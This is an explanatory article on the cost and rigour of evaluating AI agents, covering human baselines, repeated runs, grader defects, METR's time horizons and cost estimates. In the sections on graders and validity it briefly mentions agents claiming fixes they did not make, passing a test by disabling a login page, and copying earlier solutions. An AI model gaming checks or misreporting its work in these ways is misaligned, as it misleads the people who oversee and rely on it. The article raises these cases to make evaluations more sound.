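# The cost of evaluating AI agents well: human baselines, repeated runs and failure analysis, and how to make them cheaper

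## What an agent evaluation measures and what rigour requires

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model is given a goal, picks an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result and picks another action, until it stops or reaches a limit. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator gives the agent problems to solve and scores the results. A fixed set of these problems is called a benchmark. Companies use the scores to choose between products, developers use them to check whether a new model improves on the old one, and governments use them to judge, for example, how much a model could help a hacker.

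There is no sharp line between agents and other software. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that the traditional definition of an agent, anything that perceives and acts on its environment, includes a thermostat. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model, rather than a fixed program, decides what happens next.

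Many published agent scores come from running the agent once through a benchmark and counting the successes. A careful evaluation takes more time and money because it also needs people to attempt the same problems, repeated runs of the agent, and someone to read the records to find out why it succeeded or failed.

### One task from start to finish

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of fixing a security hole that lets anyone log in to a website by leaving the password box empty. The example is small enough to follow from start to finish.

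A task is one problem with fixed instructions, an environment to work in and a rule for success. Here, the instructions describe the hole and ask for a repair, and the environment is a sealed-off computer system that holds the website's source code and the programs needed to run it. On Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, each task is a folder. According to the research group Epoch AI, the folder contains an instruction, an environment in the Docker packaging format and a test script. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, also lists a known-correct solution and limits on time, memory and processing power.

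A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. It sends the model instructions, runs the command the model writes, and sends back the output.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In one run, the agent might search the code for the word "password", find that the login check skips blank entries, change two lines, run the website's existing tests and stop. In the next run, the same agent might fix only the form on the web page and leave the server vulnerable.

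The grader is the program, model or person that scores a run. For this task, a short program can try to log in with an empty password and then with no password at all. The run passes if the website refuses both. Anthropic's guide separates this outcome from the agent's closing message, since the agent may say it fixed the problem when it didn't.

The transcript records the full run, including messages, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning. For the failed run, it would show that the agent edited the form but never opened the server code, which a "fail" grade alone does not show.

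Finally, the evaluator might pay five programmers to attempt the task with the same instructions, environment and tests. If four succeed, taking half an hour on average, those figures are the task's human baseline, and the programmers are its baseliners. Evaluators need a baseline to interpret the agent's score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of ten governmental members, gives the example of a 10% score, which nobody can judge as strong or poor without a comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people.

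### Why agents are harder to test than question-answering models

A question-answering model simply answers a question, and the computer it runs on hardly affects the result. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software was reset to an identical state before each run.

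An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only these resources and kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Scores were 6 percentage points higher in the most generous setup than in the strictest. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis tools, and under a tight memory limit the system crashes before they write any of the solution. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the experiment's method to reset the limits in version 4.0.

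The choice of scaffold can also change an agent's score and running cost. Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher under one scaffold than under another. Most of the gap closed when they gave both much more time, so the better scaffold had mainly made the model faster. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*'s (2026) comparison of three scaffolds, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

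### Noise, bias and what more data can do

If an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks and it succeeds on 60, its score is 60%. Running the agent on another 100 tasks of the same sort would give a somewhat different score, perhaps 55% or 63%. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of such repeated scores from their mean. The standard error is the square root of that variance, so it gives the typical size of the scatter in the same units as the score.

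Nobody has to repeat the whole evaluation to estimate it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for scores that are either pass or fail, where p is the share of successes and n the number of tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 50.4% to 69.6%. An evaluator who computed such an interval in every evaluation would capture the long-run average about 95 times in 100. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a much larger pool of similar tasks. With four times as many tasks and the same success rate, the standard error halves to about 2.4 points and the interval narrows to between 55.2% and 64.8%.

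Bias is an error that stays in the same direction however often the evaluator repeats the measurement. Suppose the graders of one task in ten are broken and reject every solution, and that these tasks are otherwise no harder than the rest. An agent that would score 60% with working graders will then average 54%. With 100 tasks, the evaluator gets an interval of roughly 44% to 64%, which still contains 60%. With 10,000 tasks and the same share of broken graders, the interval is 53% to 55%, which does not. Averaging over more tasks reduces errors that fall in both directions, but not this bias, because broken graders only lower the score.

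Broken graders like those in this example also occur in real benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though the benchmark had gone through extensive human review before release. In one task, the grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. The repairs changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points. Anthropic's guide reports a larger change. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected the answer 96.12. After the tasks and graders were overhauled and the scaffold was made less restrictive, the score was 95%. The whole increase can't be attributed to the repairs, because the scaffold also changed, but rerunning the faulty version many times would not have produced it.

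Whether an error counts as noise or bias depends partly on what the evaluator varies. If a scaffold suits one model better than the others, that model has an advantage on every task. Adding tasks will not remove this advantage, but adding scaffolds might.

### Precision and validity

A measurement is precise when its standard error is small, and valid when it measures what its users take it to measure. A precise measurement can be completely invalid. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes them. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more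 than an agent built on GPT-4o. Repeated runs would give the same score, because the agent always does nothing, but that score would carry no information about skill in customer service.

Zhu and colleagues split the problem into task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent really succeeded. The password task can fail on either count. If an earlier run left its repair in the project's history, the agent can copy it, and the task no longer tests the ability to find a security hole. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage this way in some of its internal evaluations. If the agent switches off the login page, the website refuses all passwords, including empty ones, so the grader described above would pass the run.

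Even when the task and grader are sound, a result may not generalise beyond the test. Passing the password test is good evidence that an agent can fix that particular security hole, but weak evidence that it can secure a large company's systems. Researchers call the link between a score and the broader ability construct validity, and the link between test conditions and real ones external validity. The standard error doesn't measure either. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

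### Five questions an evaluation may answer

Official guidance now tells evaluators to settle the purpose of an evaluation first. NAAIMES gives this advice, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces draft practices that begin with defining objectives. The purpose determines which shortcuts an evaluator can take. An evaluator may want an absolute score, a ranking of agents, an upper bound on capability, a measure of reliability over repeated use, or the cause of failures. A shortcut that preserves one of these results may invalidate another, so the test for each saving discussed below is whether the evaluation can still answer its original question.

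An absolute score is the share of tasks an agent solves, which can be compared with a human baseline, for example. Bias is the most harmful kind of error here because broken graders and unrepresentative tasks shift the score directly. Cutting costs in a way that adds a little noise does less harm, provided the evaluator reports the wider confidence interval.

Benchmark errors distort rankings less than scores, because errors that affect all agents equally cancel out. When Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents before and after the repairs to Terminal-Bench, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Still, some agents moved by up to three places. The errors didn't fully cancel out because most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for weak agents.

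The reliability of a ranking also depends on what is being ranked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated what share of the variation relevant to a ranking reflects real differences. The share was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models, whatever the scaffold. Where the share was limited by testing too few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by less than 0.10. These rankings are therefore much more reliable for a buyer choosing a finished product than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better.

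Answering the remaining questions about performance takes more than an average score. Two agents can both average 50% even if agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while agent B has an even chance on every task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. With three attempts per task, A scores 50% on both measures, while B scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3.

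Someone who wants an upper bound on an agent's ability, say to judge whether it could break into a computer network, cares about pass@k and about conditions that bring out the agent's best performance. One genuine success shows that the agent can do the task, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, especially if the evaluator saved money on time limits or the scaffold. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out.

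A company needs to know how reliable an agent is before letting it handle refunds unattended, and pass^k is the more useful measure for this. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why the difference between agents like A and B matters: users can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur at random. One run per task cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure, so an evaluation without repeats cannot measure reliability. A buyer also cannot infer reliability from a rising average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved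 far less than accuracy. Besides repeated success, their measure of reliability includes whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

Scores do not show why an agent failed. To find out, a person or a program has to read the transcripts, which the evaluator must have kept in full. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) names missing context as the most common obstacle to this work. Reading every transcript is often impractical, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests starting with suspicious cases, such as runs that hit a limit or successes that took unusually few steps. This can reveal that a grader is broken, because one clear transcript can prove it. Estimating what share of all failures broken graders cause requires a random sample, because hand-picked cases would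 give a biased figure.

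## What each part of an evaluation costs

An evaluator pays for some things once per task and for others every time an agent attempts it. For one agent, the total is

total cost = T × (C + B) + T × R × A + G + L

where T is the number of tasks, C the cost of creating one task, B the cost of its human baselines, R the number of runs per task and A the price of one run. G is the total cost of grading and L the total cost of reading transcripts. An evaluator who tests several agents pays for C and B once, and for everything else again with each agent.

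Creating a task means writing the instructions, building the environment, writing the grader and checking that somebody can solve the problem. Adopting a finished benchmark saves most, but not all, of this work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of agents on nine benchmarks. Setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week until the team wrote shared software that cut the job to hours.

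### A worked example

An example evaluation has 50 tasks, with two human baselines and eight runs of one agent on each task, or 400 agent runs in total. Someone reads one transcript in ten. Experts cost $150 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, paid software developers this rate in a study in early 2025 and later lowered it.

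The table below compares tasks that take a person ten minutes with tasks that take 32 hours. In both cases, the task's author spends eight hours building it and then solves it once as a check. An agent's run on a short task costs $2, close to the leaderboard's average in 2025, and a test script grades it for almost nothing. A run on a long task costs $400 and its grading $66, the reported prices for one attempt at PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate whole research papers. Reading a transcript takes 15 minutes for a short task and four hours for a long one. The building and reading times are guesses.

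| | Ten-minute tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Creating 50 tasks | $61,250 | $300,000 |
| 100 human baselines | $2,500 | $480,000 |
| 400 agent runs | $800 | $160,000 |
| Grading | about $0 | $26,400 |
| Reading 40 transcripts | $1,500 | $24,000 |
| Total | $66,050 | $990,400 |

With ten-minute tasks, creating the tasks accounts for 93% of the total cost. Cutting the runs from eight per task to one would save only $700, or about 1%. With 32-hour tasks, the human baselines account for almost half of the total, and the same cut in runs would save $140,000 before grading. Creating these longer tasks would cost more than the baselines only if each took more than 64 hours to build and check, and the runs would cost more than the baselines only if there were more than 24 per task.

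When the evaluator reuses the tasks, each further agent costs $2,300 on the short tasks and $210,400 on the long ones. By the fourth agent, the evaluator has spent more on running, grading and reading the long tasks than on creating and baselining them. For the short tasks, that happens by the 28th agent.

### Human time

The $480,000 for long baselines is probably too low. It covers 3,200 hours of expert time, enough for two baselines on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, but assumes that every expert succeeds and that recruitment and supervision are free. If half the attempts fail, and failures take as long as successes, getting two successes per task doubles the wages to $960,000. Recruitment would then easily push the total over $1 million. Even if nobody fails, the total exceeds $1 million once an expert hour costs more than about $313 with everything included.

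Paying people less saves money but can make a baseline less accurate. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour for a second study of developers, which began in August 2025. At $50, the 3,200 hours would cost $160,000. But Becker and colleagues believe the lower rate affected which developers took part in the study, which measured how much AI tools speed up programmers. The same could happen with a baseline. If the best programmers turn the work down, the evaluator records the times of slower ones and the agent looks better by comparison.

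Human and machine costs can be far apart, as in RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems. Each attempt may last eight hours and uses between one and six H100s, a type of processor for AI work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a survey of evaluation costs from April 2026, puts the processor time for one pass by an agent at $140 to $840, excluding the cost of the model. The survey also reports that the human baseline consists of 71 expert attempts. If every attempt took the full eight hours, wages at $150 an hour would total about $85,000.

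METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

### Tasks wear out

Evaluators have to keep paying to create new tasks, because a set of tasks becomes less useful as agents learn to solve all of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability. To do so by testing alone, METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks. New tasks will usually be longer and more expensive than the ones they replace.

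The extra tasks make estimates at the top of the scale more precise. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the time humans take to complete tasks that an agent is predicted to complete at a given rate, here 50%. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval is still wide, with a central estimate of 320 minutes and an upper limit of 729.

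Having models create the tasks would be an obvious way to cut costs. METR tried something close to this for its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. They found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

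This is evidence against handing the design of an evaluation to a model, because design requires judgement about what is worth measuring. We can conclude little from it about the more routine parts of creating an evaluation. Once a person has chosen the problem, a model might still write the test script or package the environment, and for short tasks those jobs may take up most of the hours.

### The price of a run

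Tokens are the main cost of most agent runs, and the token bill grows faster than the number of steps because the scaffold typically sends the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over a run of ten steps and 5.05 million, about 92 times as many, over a run of 100 steps.

Prices per token also vary widely between models. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025, when a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1, $1.25 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, the input tokens in the 100-step run would have cost about $76, $6.31 and $0.51. Many providers charge less for cached text, which the model has already processed in an earlier step, so actual bills can be much lower. Prices also go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%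 between the model's release and the study.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or $1.84 per run. The cost varied widely between benchmarks. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average. Running one on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, cost over $450 on average. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

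The range was wider still on the live leaderboard in April 2026. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the cheapest pass through a benchmark cost 12 cents, on the scientific programming tasks of SciCode, and the most expensive cost $2,829, on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning. The survey also cites a reproduction by Ndzomga that cost $46,000 for 242 agent evaluations. It calls the reproduction independent, but a Franck Ndzomga is among the leaderboard's authors, so the agreement between the two totals may be only a weak check.

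Hardware is a large part of the cost of some benchmarks. In MLE-Bench, an agent has 24 hours on one graphics processor to train machine-learning models for each of 75 competitions. That is 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at the survey's rate of $1.50 an hour. Tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview model bring the total to roughly $5,500, or $73 per run. A cheaper model would reduce only the token cost, which is about half the total.

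### Spending more does not reliably raise the score

More expensive agents on the leaderboard don't always score higher, so an evaluator may not have to pay for them to find the best possible performance. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so it isn't clear which agent is better, but the second cost about nine times as much. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

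More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings of the same models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper option or mix of options at least matched the accuracy of the most expensive model.

Still, agents that used more tokens tended to score higher on six of the nine benchmarks. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on capability may therefore have to try several configurations, including expensive ones that turn out to be useless. Someone choosing a product can drop an agent as soon as another one does as well for less.

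The $40,000 also paid for only one run per task for each combination of agent and benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* multiplies that bill by eight to estimate that eight runs would cost about $320,000. This is reasonable for tokens and computing time, since every repeat starts from the beginning. By April 2026 the leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

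### Grading and reading

A test script that checks whether a website rejects an empty password costs almost nothing to run. Grading becomes expensive when success has many parts and needs judgement. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and its grading scheme contains 8,316 criteria. A language model, called the judge model, grades the runs against them.

The April 2026 survey gives prices for agents built on OpenAI's o1, which was already an old model by then. Running the agent on one paper costs about $400 in model fees, or about $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with the smaller o3-mini costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total, and processor time brings the full evaluation to roughly $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of the runs. Running the full evaluation eight times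 with o3-mini as the grader would cost about $76,000.

OpenAI also offers a reduced version, PaperBench Code-Dev, because many groups cannot afford the original. The agent writes the code, but the evaluator doesn't run it to check whether it reproduces the paper's results. This halves the cost of the runs to about $4,000 and cuts grading to $10 per paper. A high score on Code-Dev shows that an agent can write plausible replication code, but that code can still crash or produce the wrong numbers.

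Reading transcripts is cheap in the worked example only because the evaluator reads 40 of them. If people had spent 15 minutes on each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs, the reading would have taken about 5,400 hours. At $150 an hour, it would have cost roughly $815,000, or 20 times as much as the runs. Kapoor and colleagues instead used language models to search transcripts from four of the benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

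Waiting until all the runs are finished to read the transcripts can also be expensive. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, researchers who searched the transcripts found that one scaffold contained examples from the test itself, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. Reading a few transcripts from a small trial might have exposed the problem for a fraction of the money.

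### Who can afford this

At these prices, many groups outside the AI companies can run only parts of an evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists are limited by money before technical ability. Its example of an ordinary research project compares six models, running each one three times. On PaperBench, at $9,500 per pass, that would cost $171,000.

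Investigations of the most capable systems cost more. METR's figures from October 2026 are about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid allowance for using a company's models) over six days, and more than $10 million for a rigorous two-month study. Few independent organisations could pay for such a study. METR is an exception, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, but a single study at that price would take about a seventh of the money. Even METR says in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements or lead it to skip a model.

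Free use of the models covers part of the cost. METR receives access and tokens from AI companies, and OpenAI gave credits to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the worked example, free credits would save up to $160,000 on the long tasks but would not reduce the $780,000 for creation and baselines. Accepting credits also makes an evaluator depend on the companies whose products it tests, even if it takes no cash from them. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

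Groups that can't afford new runs can sometimes use old ones. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their transcripts, so a university team can study why those agents failed without paying for the runs again. The April 2026 survey argues that evaluators should routinely share such records in a common format, because companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for overlapping tests. Shared transcripts don't help with a model that nobody has tested, and trying a different scaffold or time limit still means paying for new runs.

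## What a human baseline measures

Human baselines account for almost half the cost of the long tasks in the worked example. What they measure depends on what the evaluator records. A score baseline is the share of tasks people solve, or their average mark. A time baseline is how long they take. A success threshold is a pass mark that the evaluator derives from people's results and applies to the agent.

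In the password example, four of the five programmers succeeded, so their score baseline is 80%. An agent that succeeds in 60% of its runs does worse than they did. The time baseline of 30 minutes places the task on a scale of difficulty and doesn't affect that comparison. It stays at 30 minutes whether the agent finishes in two minutes or two hours.

Evaluators need a threshold for success when a solution can be better or worse rather than just right or wrong. One task in RE-Bench, METR's research-engineering benchmark, is to make a program run as fast as possible. METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) counted an agent's run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Because the threshold is an average, the people whose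 scores set it would often miss it themselves, about half the time if their scores are spread evenly around it. An agent that succeeds in half its runs is therefore roughly as good as a typical person in the baseline group.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

The choice of people depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, aims to compare AI systems with the full range of human cognitive ability. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. Such a sample would be nearly useless for a task like fixing a subtle bug in a machine-learning library, because almost everybody would score zero. A system could also beat 99% of adults at programming and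 still be worse than most programmers. METR instead hires professionals with relevant experience.

The same people can also get very different scores under different conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 153 people questions about images. In the main study, people were right 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked. They were right only 66.9% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the human score from the brief viewing and six beat the score from unlimited viewing. The same model could therefore be called "superhuman" or not depending on how the people were tested, which few benchmark reports mention.

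A human baseline also depends on the tools people have. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. The participants in HumanVQA reached 60.6% at best, even though they had only two answers to choose from. The comparison is rough because these participants saw a sample of the questions. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

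In a human baseline for agents, the most important decision about tools is whether people may use AI. METR banned some AI tools in most of its baselines but allowed AI help on RE-Bench. *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI, and points out that people finish sooner with AI help. Their shorter times give an agent that solves the same tasks a shorter time horizon. On RE-Bench the time is fixed at eight hours, so AI help raises the pass mark instead. A baseline with AI help can be useful to a company that needs to know whether an agent can match its programmers with their usual AI tools. A researcher tracking AI progress over several years needs a baseline without AI, so that the human standard doesn't improve whenever the tools do.

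### How METR times its baseliners

METR's time-horizon study is the best-documented large example of time baselines for agents. Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 97 tasks from HCAST and 66 single-step tasks that take a few seconds. HCAST is a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The study used over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

The HCAST baseliners were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR generally gives people the same instructions and possible actions as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio so reviewers could catch cheating. Contractors earned a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than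 other baseliners.

Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. They discarded failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools. For each task, they took the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples. A slow attempt may take four times as long as a fast one whether the task is short or long. The geometric mean also predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary average did. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

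The single-step tasks needed a different method because the usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds to each attempt. METR's own employees did these tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The baseline times at the bottom of METR's scale therefore come from employees, while the others come from contractors.

Even with accurate timing, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead may partly explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that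 range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase in an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Why METR dropped failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent on each task would have taken far more attempts than they could afford. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some contractors lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom or an interruption.

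The pay scheme probably made this worse. A contractor stuck on a hard task could spend hours on it and still miss the bonus, so it made financial sense to guess or give up and move on to an easier task. Including these attempts could make a task look quick, because a contractor who gave up after ten minutes would be recorded as taking ten minutes.

However, dropping failures also biases the baseline, making it too short whenever the people who fail are those who would have needed longest. Suppose three people would need two, four and eight hours to finish a task, and each gives up after five hours if they haven't finished. The evaluator records two successes, with a geometric mean of 2.8 hours. If the third person had carried on to the end, the mean would have been four hours.

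Underestimating how long people need for a task makes agents look less capable. If a task takes people four hours but the baseline puts it at 2.8, an agent that solves it half the time is credited with only a 2.8-hour task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be greatest on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

METR's note on limitations describes another option, survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It would treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Someone who gives up after ten minutes would then have little influence on the result, because almost every task takes longer than that. The method would work well if people's reasons for stopping were unrelated to how much more time they needed. That is doubtful here, because the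 contractors who were furthest from a solution had the most to gain by giving up.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method for agents to the baseliners and found a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same study, had already overtaken experienced professionals in 2025.

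Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme, which made it profitable to give up, left the human figure artificially low. Their explanation is plausible, but the 1.5 hours reflects both what people could do and how long they were willing to try. Paying a second group by the hour, with no bonus for speed, would help separate the two.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates despite these problems. METR usually sets its horizon at a 50% success rate, but people succeed less than half the time on very long tasks. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners gives them a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks. The post therefore looks for the task length at which agents stop being more reliable than people. For GPT-5, that was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8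 months.

Whether this is the better measure depends on why the baseliners failed. If they failed because the tasks were hard, requiring a 50% success rate from an agent holds it to a standard that professionals don't meet. If they failed because they preferred to move on to an easier task, the measure rewards agents for persisting at tasks that contractors left for better-paid work. The post projects that AI will overtake people at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if the assumed human success rate on 16-hour tasks is raised from 22% to 80%. Both dates also depend on extending the human curve far beyond the longest tasks that anyone attempted. The curve gives a human success rate of about 3% on tasks that take a month, though professionals routinely finish projects of that length.

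### Contractors and maintainers

The largest measured difference between groups of people comes from a small experiment in the same paper. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own software projects and compared the times of its maintainers, who look after the code every day, with those of outside contractors. The table lists the four problems with times from both groups.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
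|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio, on problem 8, is probably an underestimate, because the maintainers gave the contractor's solution only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it needed changes before they could use it. The contractor on problem 9-2, however, worked on a slightly different version. Four problems from a single project are enough to show that a gap exists, but not to estimate its size for other software.

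The contractors were competent programmers who didn't know the project. They had to look up the tools it used and remind themselves of statistical methods that the maintainers used all the time. Three models tested on the same problems knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. One of the quickest jobs for a maintainer was adding simple comments to ten files, and the models never completed it in about 30 attempts. Overall, contractor times predicted the models' success reasonably well and maintainer times did not.

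This supports using outside contractors' times to place tasks on a difficulty scale for agents, since an agent also starts without knowing the project. But it doesn't show that an agent with a two-hour horizon can do two hours of a company employee's work. If the gap on these four problems held more widely, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about six to 24 minutes.

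METR's times may therefore be too long for experts who know the code, as METR warns, and too short for the average contractor, because they leave out failed attempts. An evaluator can't assume that these biases cancel out, since they concern different people, and has to say which group the baseline represents before calling it too high or too low.

### What baseline errors do to time horizons

To calculate an agent's time horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to its successes and failures:

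p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

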